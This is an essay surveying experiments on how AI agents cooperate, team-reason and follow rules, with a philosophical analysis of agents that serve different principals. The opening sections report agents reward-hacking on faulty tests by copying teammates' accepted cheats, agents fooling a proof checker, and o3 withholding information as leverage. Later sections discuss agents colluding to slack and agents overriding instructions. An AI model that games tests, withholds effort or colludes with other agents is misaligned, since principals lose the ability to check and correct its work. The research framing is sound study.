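An agent that keeps a rule when it works alone may not keep it in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade it to write code specially to pass the tests and told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Agents could cheat by making their code return the wrong answer the test expected.

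Many agents could also see a record of their teammates' submissions. The system automatically marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted successful cheats. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which produced these results:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
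| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The habit could also carry over to a new problem. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

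Vaid thinks that agents may have taken acceptance as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But this effect does not require a team, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they learned only that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. A teammate's code also shows an agent how to cheat, which may explain why agents copied rejected cheats. The evidence is mixed on whether it matters that the cheat came from a teammate. In one experiment, crediting a cheat to a teammate made no difference. In another, all 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat, while 72 of 84 copied the same code when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt.

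These agents were not choosing a joint plan, and the experiments did not let an agent benefit its teammates by cheating, so the results do not show that AI agents will break a constraint for the good of a team. An agent that takes acceptance as permission may think that the rule no longer applies, rather than that the team's interests outweigh it. The rule was also an instruction about software tests, and agents might treat a rule against deceiving a person differently. The results do show that testing an agent alone is a poor way to predict whether it will keep a rule around other agents.

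Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to fool the proof checker, and the platform automatically added its accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

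Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach a team before a cheat is accepted. It is still unclear whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

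## Do today's AI agents reason as team members or universalizers?

AI agents often cooperate in experiments, but few results are clear evidence of team reasoning or of universalizing, which means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. An agent built on a language model might also cooperate because it imitates the human text it learned from, or because its instructions favour cooperation. These explanations often predict the same choice, so the most useful experiments are those where their predictions differ.

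### Estimating preferences from choices

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, play three games that 112 people had played in an earlier study. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then keeps it all or returns a share. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other refuses. Each game had six versions with different payoffs, and GPT-4o played each version 50 times.

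The researchers fitted the choices with a formula that includes the Kantian weight κ of homo moralis, a dislike of earning less than the other player, and a dislike of earning more. They then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of the sequential dilemma. One copy learned from the choices of a purely self-interested player, and the other from those of a player with a κ of 0.5.

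| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperates | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other defects | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Estimated Kantian weight κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Estimated dislike of earning more | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

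GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, but its Kantian weight was only half as large as theirs. One version of the dilemma helps explain why. A lone defector got 90, a lone cooperator got 10, and two cooperators got 45 each. Players were equally likely to move first or second. If every first player cooperated and every second player then defected, everyone would average 50, more than the 45 they would get by always cooperating. A universalizer would therefore defect when moving second, but GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time.

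GPT-4o also did not seem to predict others' choices from its own. It returned cooperation 98% of the time as second player, but predicted that 67% of second players would do so. Simple obedience doesn't explain its choices, because it still cooperated often when the prompt described it as self-interested. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may have followed a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, by contrast, hardly cooperated at all.

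The extra training changed behaviour in the intended direction. In the version where universalizers should take advantage of a cooperator, the moral copy cooperated in return only 32% of the time. But neither copy fully learned its formula. The self-interested copy refused every offer of 15 in the ultimatum game, although refusing left it with 10. The moral copy always returned money in a trust game where keeping it would have gained 40. Universalizing gave no reason to return the money, since players would average 50 either way.

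In a simulated market with two sellers, the moral copy charged less than the competitive price when the prompt stressed competition. This was also unexpected, because a universalizer that judged by its own profit would want both sellers to charge more. The training may have made the model "moral" in a broader sense than the formula describes.

### What happens if everyone overfishes?

An earlier experiment tested universalizing more directly. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. When the lake is full, the agents can take 10 tons each and the stock will still return to 100 tons. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river.

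Of fifteen models, GPT-4o did best, but its groups preserved the resource for the full twelve months in only 53% of runs. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. With the warning, groups lasted four months longer on average.

This result is weaker evidence for universalizing than it appears, because the sentence included the sustainable limit, which many of the models could not reliably calculate. Even a selfish agent could use that number, since it will catch more over a year if the fish survive. A better test would give some agents the limit alone and ask others only "What if everyone did that?"

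Newer agents do not always carry out the best plan they find. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a version of GovSim could write rules as short programs and vote on them. They wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those rules down. Letting the agents reason for longer helped only partly.

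### Cooperating with agents that think alike

The clearest evidence about how recent models reason in a dilemma comes from Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0 to 100% for how similar the two players were. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but stopped cooperating as the score rose further.

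The researchers used another model to classify the players' written reasoning. Players usually considered their own payoff and rarely the combined payoff. As similarity rose, more of them reasoned that the other player would probably make the same choice. This reasoning is Hofstadter's superrationality, which doesn't require a team objective. It also differs from the moral view of a simple Kantian optimizer, who would cooperate at any level of similarity.

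In the booking game, suppose both agents plan to hold back, and Ana's agent thinks that if it switched to flooding, Ben's agent would do the same with probability *b*. Flooding would then give Ana an average of 4 − 3*b*, which is less than the 3 she gets when both hold back if *b* is above one third. This is the same threshold as for κ in homo moralis, but *b* is a belief about the other agent and κ is a moral weight. As with superrationality in general, the belief is reasonable only if the agents really do think alike.

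Some models cooperated even when the score did not support that prediction. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so at high scores that came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. The word "similarity" may have prompted them to cooperate. The study collected only ten answers for each decision, and the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its choice.

### Matching without messages

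Language models often coordinate well when they have the same interests but cannot communicate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments that Bardsley and colleagues had run with people. The instructions were to pick an answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to coordinate with a partner.

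In the main comparison, seven open-weight models matched one another more often than people did when simply picking an option. Their advantage shrank when they had to guess or coordinate, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. Team reasoners should do better when they know they need to match, but these models seem to have matched partly because of similar habits, such as choosing central options. More reasoning did not help either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on a list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

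Similar habits are a problem when agents need to do different things. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model collect coloured balls without communicating. In one version, an agent could take a ball only if the other did not choose it at the same moment. With randomness turned off, the agents kept choosing the same ball and never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower".

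One remedy was a prompt that had each agent predict the other's choice and respond to it. The researchers compared this with a second prompt, which had each agent work out how the team should divide the task and then do the part that fitted its role. Across their tests with balls, survey areas and household searches, the second prompt raised the success rate from 71% to almost 100%. In GovSim, it raised the total gain from 207 to 400.

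Working out a joint plan and doing one's part in it is very close to team reasoning. The result shows that language models can reason this way and that doing so helps them coordinate. But the models were following steps in a prompt, so the result does not show that they would do so unprompted.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

AI agents do not always cooperate when told to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten agents to maximise the group's revenue. Each agent had tasks that required information held by others. Sharing was free, and an agent kept a copy of anything it shared, but it earned money only from completing its own tasks.

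| Model | Share of the best possible result | When software made all requests | When software answered all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but achieved a third as much. But general capability hardly predicted results across all eight models, so the study does not show that capable models usually cooperate less. When software answered every request, o3 did very well, which suggests that it understood the task but withheld information. About 39% of o3's private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage (in one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip"), compared with none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

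The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. It answered nearly 95% of requests in the ordinary version and did much worse when software made the requests. The large number of automatic requests may itself have changed how it behaved.

A team reasoner with the assigned objective would share freely, and so would a universalizer, because it would earn more if everyone shared. Neither explanation fits o3. It was more plausibly imitating human bargaining, although the notes cannot prove this. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, almost tripled o3's results, while explicit instructions to answer requests and submit finished tasks raised them by 83%. The models that shared from the start may have been reasoning as a team or just following instructions.

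Evidence about other reasoning models is mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on public goods games, reports that reasoning models free-rode more than ordinary models, which almost never did. But *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared 41 open-weight models in six group games and found no such difference on average.

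### Favouring one's own group

Bacharach thought a shared label might make people identify with a group. If it did the same for AI agents, they might be readier to reason as members of that group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) assigned agents to groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, then had each agent divide ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. In many models, the label alone led agents to give several more points to the member of their own group. But when agents could keep points for themselves, the typical gap among those models fell from about 6 points to 2.

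Agents were influenced more by what they had seen others do. After ten rounds in which agents shared points, most of the 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group much more strongly, even when dividing points between strangers. Chen then gave some agents false histories. Favouritism almost disappeared when the history showed everyone sharing equally, and when it showed an agent's group favouring outsiders, the agent favoured outsiders too. The agents were imitating others' behaviour, as Vaid's agents did when they copied accepted cheats.

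Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, at first seemed immune to favouring their own group because they split points almost evenly after live play. But GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to an invented history of favouritism. The experiment had only four to eight groups of agents for each model and condition, and changes in wording removed the effect in some smaller models. Giving more to one's own group also differs from choosing a joint plan for it.

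### Are the agents imitating people?

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' results in coordination games were much more alike. The spread in cooperation rates is hard to explain if models simply reproduce human behaviour from their training text, which includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, because models trained on similar text should then cooperate at similar rates. Differences in training probably matter a great deal, since rates rose across generations of Google's models and fell across several generations of OpenAI's smaller ones.

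The final round of a repeated game is informative because no one can reward or punish the players afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in earlier rounds but never in the last, as a loyal agent would if it had cooperated only for later rewards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people. It often mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its reasoning, which is consistent with both team reasoning and a moral habit.

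Models also react differently from people when their partners change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), cooperation among people fell from 56% with a fixed partner to 29% with changing partners, while most of the models cooperated about as much or more when partners changed. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents reproduce overall levels of cooperation better than they reproduce individual people's responses to their neighbours.

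### Tests that could separate the explanations

A good way to start is to compare a game of shared interests with a dilemma. In one game Kumar and colleagues used, each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and gets twice the lowest effort anyone makes, minus their own. The best joint plan is for everyone to choose 10, and as in Hi-Lo, nobody gains by leaving it. In another game, the dilemma, each player takes up to 10 units from a common pool. Everyone gets 30 if nobody takes anything and 10 if everyone takes the maximum, but each unit a player takes raises that player's own payoff by 0.7.

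Team reasoners aiming for the highest total would choose the best joint plan in both games, and so would universalizers. The models came close to that plan 64% of the time in the effort game but only 0.5% of the time in the common-pool game, so most of these agents seem to be neither. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

To separate team reasoning from universalizing, researchers also need a dilemma in which the principals have unequal stakes. Suppose Ana needs an appointment urgently:

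| | Ben's agent holds back | Ben's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent holds back** | Ana 6, Ben 6 | Ana 0, Ben 7 |
| **Ana's agent floods** | Ana 11, Ben 3 | Ana 5, Ben 4 |

Flooding is still better for each agent's own principal whatever the other agent does, so two ordinary loyal agents both flood. Two simple Kantian optimizers both hold back, because each principal then gets 6, which is more than it gets if both flood. A team that maximizes the total has only Ana's agent flood, for a total of 14. A team that requires every principal to gain would have both agents hold back, so the experimenters would have to specify the team's objective.

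An altruist that individually aims for the highest total would make the same choices as that team. Bardsley and colleagues' matching game could help tell them apart. Team reasoners choose the only option worth 9, while an altruist that treats its partner's choice as random picks one of the three options worth 10.

The experimenters could check for imitation by using unfamiliar payoffs and neutral labels, so that agents cannot rely on well-known examples. They could check for obedience by keeping the game the same while telling agents to serve Ana, telling them to serve the group, or not telling them whom to serve. An agent that holds back only when told to serve the group may simply be following instructions.

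### Agents with different principals

Few of these experiments gave agents different principals. Most gave each agent its own points or gave the whole group one goal. The agents in Project Deal represented different people but only haggled over goods. Each agent in Vending-Bench Arena ran its own business.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied dilemmas closer to the booking game. In one of their examples, many users' assistants share an online service, which slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. They asked three models to write strategies for three such dilemmas, with instructions to be either selfish or collective, and then turned the strategies into programs.

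In one simulation, 512 simulated users each chose a model and one of the two kinds of instruction, and tended to copy users whose assistants earned more. When the assistants played in larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and total payoffs were low. These users cared only about payoffs, so real people might choose differently. But the result suggests that even if agents cooperate when told to, their users may stop telling them to.

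## Could AI agents with different principals reason as one team?

AI agents with different principals can coherently reason as one team, but only if something settles in advance which team each belongs to when it chooses. Team reasoning doesn't settle this by itself. A person who starts to think of herself and a stranger as "us" may be acting only for herself, but Ana's agent is already acting for Ana when it meets Ben's.

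### What membership requires

In the simplest version of the theory Gold and Sugden describe, the members of a team see themselves as one agent, share an objective, have common knowledge of both, and are ready to do their parts. Feelings and consciousness are not among these conditions. The philosophers Carol Rovane and Philip Pettit have a stricter concept of a group agent, which must be able to keep its judgments consistent. Gold and Sugden point out that two strangers pushing a car would not qualify, although they may well use team reasoning. Two booking agents that deal with each other for a few seconds could use it too. Gold and Sugden picture a group's reasoning as an open meeting at which someone announces each premise and everyone acknowledges it. Software agents could do this in a few messages, but an announced premise could still be false.

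Gold also distinguishes seeing a group as a single agent from seeing oneself as part of it. Ana's agent could therefore work out what Ana and Ben should do as a pair without being part of the pair.

### Who would the members be?

The two agents might form a team of their own, for which they would need a shared objective. They lack one as long as one agent wants Ana to do well and the other wants Ben to. If they adopt the total of Ana's and Ben's payoffs as their objective, they will hold back, and both principals will benefit. But Ana and Ben are still not members of this team, since they did not choose its objective and have no say in its plans.

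The agents could also adopt an objective that has nothing to do with their principals. Suppose both aim to use as little computing time as possible, so they agree to look for free slots once a day instead of continually. Each principal might then get 2 instead of 3, even though the agents made no mistake in their team reasoning.

In a team of principals, Ana and Ben are the members and their agents only represent them, so the conditions of membership must hold for Ana and Ben, who may never have heard of each other. Ana's agent can't make her part of a team just by reasoning as if she were. Schwengerer's *We-mode as Layered Agency* describes people who wrongly believe that they have a joint commitment with somebody. They do their part and complain when the other person doesn't, and the other person can fairly reply that there was no agreement. Without a mandate from both principals, Ana's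 agent would be in the same position if it held back and then complained that Ben's agent had flooded.

Schwengerer also gives an example of how a mandate can arise. Three friends agree that one of them will pick a restaurant, and from then on that person can commit all three to a choice. Ana and Ben could do something similar without knowing each other's names. When they sign up for the booking system, they could accept terms under which their agents cooperate with the agents of everyone else who has accepted.

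With layered teams, each agent belongs to one team with its principal and to a wider one with the other agent. Schwengerer thinks people move easily between teams like this. A philosopher may reason as a member of her department at one time and of her football team at another, with different goals each time. Layered teams seem the most realistic picture of an AI agent, since Ana's agent doesn't stop working for her when it cooperates with Ben's. But the department and the football team rarely disagree about the same act, whereas the booking agent's two teams favour opposite answers to the one choice it has to make.

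### Two teams and one choice

If Ana and her agent are a team whose objective is Ana's payoff, the team's best plan is for the agent to flood, since Ana can only wait. If the team is instead the two booking agents, and its objective is their principals' total payoff, the best plan is for both agents to hold back.

The answers to "What should I do?" and "What should we do?" are each right for a different agent. Gold and Sugden accept that a person may feel drawn to both, but instrumental reasoning cannot resolve this conflict, just as it cannot determine what people should want when they are unsure of their aims.

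If Bacharach and Sugden are right that every goal belongs to some agent, the agent also can't compare the two teams from a standpoint outside both. Asking which team does more for Ana, as Hurley might suggest, only leads back to the booking game. Gold's survey of the field calls membership of several groups an obvious subject for research but reports little or no work on it.

This objection reveals a gap in team reasoning rather than a contradiction. As Petersson (2016) points out in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, the two agents would face no dilemma if they really were one agent. They would pick the best of the four joint plans. An agent wholly on Ana's side would have no difficulty either, because it would flood. An agent is incoherent if it changes sides partway through its reasoning. For example, Ana's agent might infer that Ben's agent will hold back because both agents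 know they are a team, and then flood for Ana's sake. But if Ana's agent isn't reasoning as a member of the team, the agents can't both know that they are a team, so it has no basis for that inference.

Three proposals might fill the gap: authorisation in advance, Tuomela's account of group membership, and Anderson's appeal to a wider community. To test them, suppose Ana and Ben have each told their agent to hold back as a pair. The agents confirm this to each other at nine and must send their requests at noon, but at eleven Ana has second thoughts.

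| What Ana does at eleven | Her agent | Ben's agent | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the mandate | Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Withdraws it and tells Ben | Floods | Floods | 1 | 1 |
| Withdraws it secretly | Floods | Holds back | 4 | 0 |

### Authorisation in advance

Ana can decide which team comes first by telling her agent to reason as one of the pair whenever Ben's agent has the same mandate, so no neutral standpoint is needed. Like hiring a cooperative lawyer, this can get her a payoff of 3 and never leaves her worse off, as long as the agents can check each other's mandates before they choose. Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010), in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, argue that both standard game theory and Bacharach's theory neglect this stage, when people share information before they decide.

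At noon, however, Ana's side could still gain 1 by flooding, so it is unclear why the decision at nine should bind her agent. Some philosophers think a plan can make such restraint rational. On their accounts, as *Planning in the we-mode* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) describes them, an act can be rational without maximising expected utility if it serves a long-term goal. Gold suggests that a person's earlier and later selves can form a team. Someone who decides in the morning to skip dessert can resist it in the evening by doing that evening's part in the plan. Ana's agent could treat the decision at nine in the same way. But the same gap reappears, because instrumental reasoning can't require the agent to identify with Ana's side as it was at nine, so developers would have to train the agent not to reconsider the decision.

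Since an agent acts subject to its principal's control, Ana can call hers off at eleven, but whether she is still committed to Ben is a separate question. Schwengerer holds that only a joint decision can change a joint commitment, and that people who agree to go for a walk together accept that neither will leave without saying so. The mandates could include a similar term, under which each lasts until the other side has had a day's notice. If Ana then ordered her agent to flood without giving Ben that notice, it could refuse because she had accepted the term. By keeping to it, she would lose 1 on the day she changed her mind and spare Ben a loss of 3. If either principal could withdraw in secret, neither would have much reason to rely on the other's mandate.

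Authorisation therefore works well in the booking game, but there the agents hardly need team reasoning. An agent ordered to hold back whenever the other agent has the same orders only has to obey. It needs team reasoning when its mandate is open-ended, such as "do your part in whatever plan is best for both of us", because it must then work out what that plan is. But such a mandate may be too vague to count as Ana's consent.

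### Reasoning as a member or as a supporter

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela distinguished reasoning as a group member (the we-mode) from reasoning as an individual who favours the group (the pro-group I-mode). His *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* gives three criteria for the we-mode. As Schwengerer describes them, members act for a reason that has authority for the group, they are collectively committed, and they stand or fall together, so that nobody achieves the group's goal unless everyone does. Petersson explains that Tuomela matched the we-mode with Bacharach's team reasoner, who asks "What should we do?" Someone reasoning in the pro-group I-mode asks instead "What should I do for us?"

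A member and a supporter both hold back while the mandates last, but they act differently if Ana withdraws openly and Ben accepts this. The collective commitment has then ended, so a member goes back to serving Ana and floods. A supporter, which simply favours the pair and wants the highest total, still holds back while Ben's agent floods, and Ana gets nothing. So Ana is safer with an agent that can fully join a team than with one that merely sympathises with it, because withdrawing does not end the supporter's concern for Ben.

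Tuomela's view also counts against withdrawing in secret. According to *Group Morality and Moral Groups*, we-mode groups may all have a norm that restricts a member's right to leave without permission. Tuomela stressed that such norms are not moral norms, since a gang of criminals can have them too. Some critics think this part of the theory has implausible implications for members' autonomy. A permission rule would let Ben keep Ana's agent in the team against her will, so a duty to give notice seems better.

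However, Tuomela's distinction between "I" and "we" doesn't resolve the clash between the two teams. Ana's agent is a group member whether it reasons as part of her side or as part of the pair, so the distinction can't help it choose between them. Petersson also doubts that Tuomela's explicit analyses capture the change of perspective that the distinction depends on.

Schwengerer's own account, which is more helpful here, treats group membership as a temporary layer over a person's ordinary aims. He takes this idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on games. Someone who plays *Super Mario Kart* for the struggle temporarily adopts the goal of winning. They keep their other aims in the background and can stop playing if something more important comes up. On this view, an agent's ordinary aims can justify joining a team and can also lead the agent to leave it.

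But the layer is useless if the agent returns to those aims too readily. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he offered his father free cash to prolong the game, and so was no longer properly trying to win. Similarly, if Ana's agent asks at noon whether membership is still worthwhile, it will flood. It should instead watch for things like a withdrawn mandate, evidence that Ben's agent won't do its part, or harm to somebody outside the team.

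### A community that includes every identity

Elizabeth Anderson agrees with Bacharach that an agent must know who it is before it can work out what is rational. As Gold and Sugden describe her account, members of a group deliberate on the principle that a reason for one of them must be a reason for all. But she thinks morality requires people to reconcile their various identities by identifying with a community that includes them all. She calls this community the Kingdom of Ends, after Kant.

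In the booking game, that community would include Ana, Ben and everyone else who needs an appointment. If a gain of 1 for Ana is a reason to flood, so is a gain of 1 for Ben, and both lose when both agents flood. The community would therefore favour restraint. It would also include the buyers whom a price cartel harms. Neither of the other proposals protects them, because two sellers can authorise a cartel and their agents can cooperate faithfully within it.

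Such a community might still accept agents who favour their principals, much as societies accept lawyers who favour their clients, because people benefit from having somebody on their side. Restraint would then be one limit on the agent's role, which is close to Parfit's revision. But appealing to a community doesn't show how much loyalty its members would accept.

Ana also can't withdraw from this community at eleven. Even if she ordered her agent to flood secretly, it would still have a reason to warn Ben's agent. That may be the right result here, but an agent that overrides its instructions whenever it thinks humanity would want it to is hard for any principal to control. Anderson gives no argument that reason, as well as morality, requires this identification, and Gold concludes that any principles for choosing an identity would have to go beyond instrumental rationality. Developers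 and principals may be able to choose an AI agent's identity through its training and instructions, but they would still need a reason to prefer one identity to another.

### Would principals want such agents?

Even if agents can coherently reason as a team, their principals may not want them to. Ana would like her agent to be able to cooperate with Ben's when this gets her 3 instead of 1. But the same ability would let the two agents agree to search for slots only once a day. Normally, Ana might compare her appointments with Ben's and discover that her agent was slacking. If both agents slack, the comparison won't show it, so cooperation between agents can remove one of the principals' best checks on them.

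Principals can reduce this risk by setting the team's objective themselves and requiring their agents to report every joint plan. How well this works may depend on what makes an agent identify with a team. If a common label or a shared fate can make agents do so, as Bacharach believed of people, a principal's mandate may not reliably start or stop it. Sugden's version of team reasoning seems safer for principals, because an agent could treat valid mandates as part of the assurance it needs before acting as a team member.

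Two agents built on the same model are not automatically one agent. Unless they share information, nothing keeps their judgments consistent, even if they often agree. Their similarity may help them predict each other, but different instructions from Ana and Ben can still lead them to different choices. Their similarity also makes the two agents an obvious team for them to identify with, and that team excludes both principals. They may already share a principal, since Anthropic counts itself among the principals of every Claude agent. A developer in that position could give both agents the same rules about mandates and notice, but Ana would then have to trust a company that also serves Ben.
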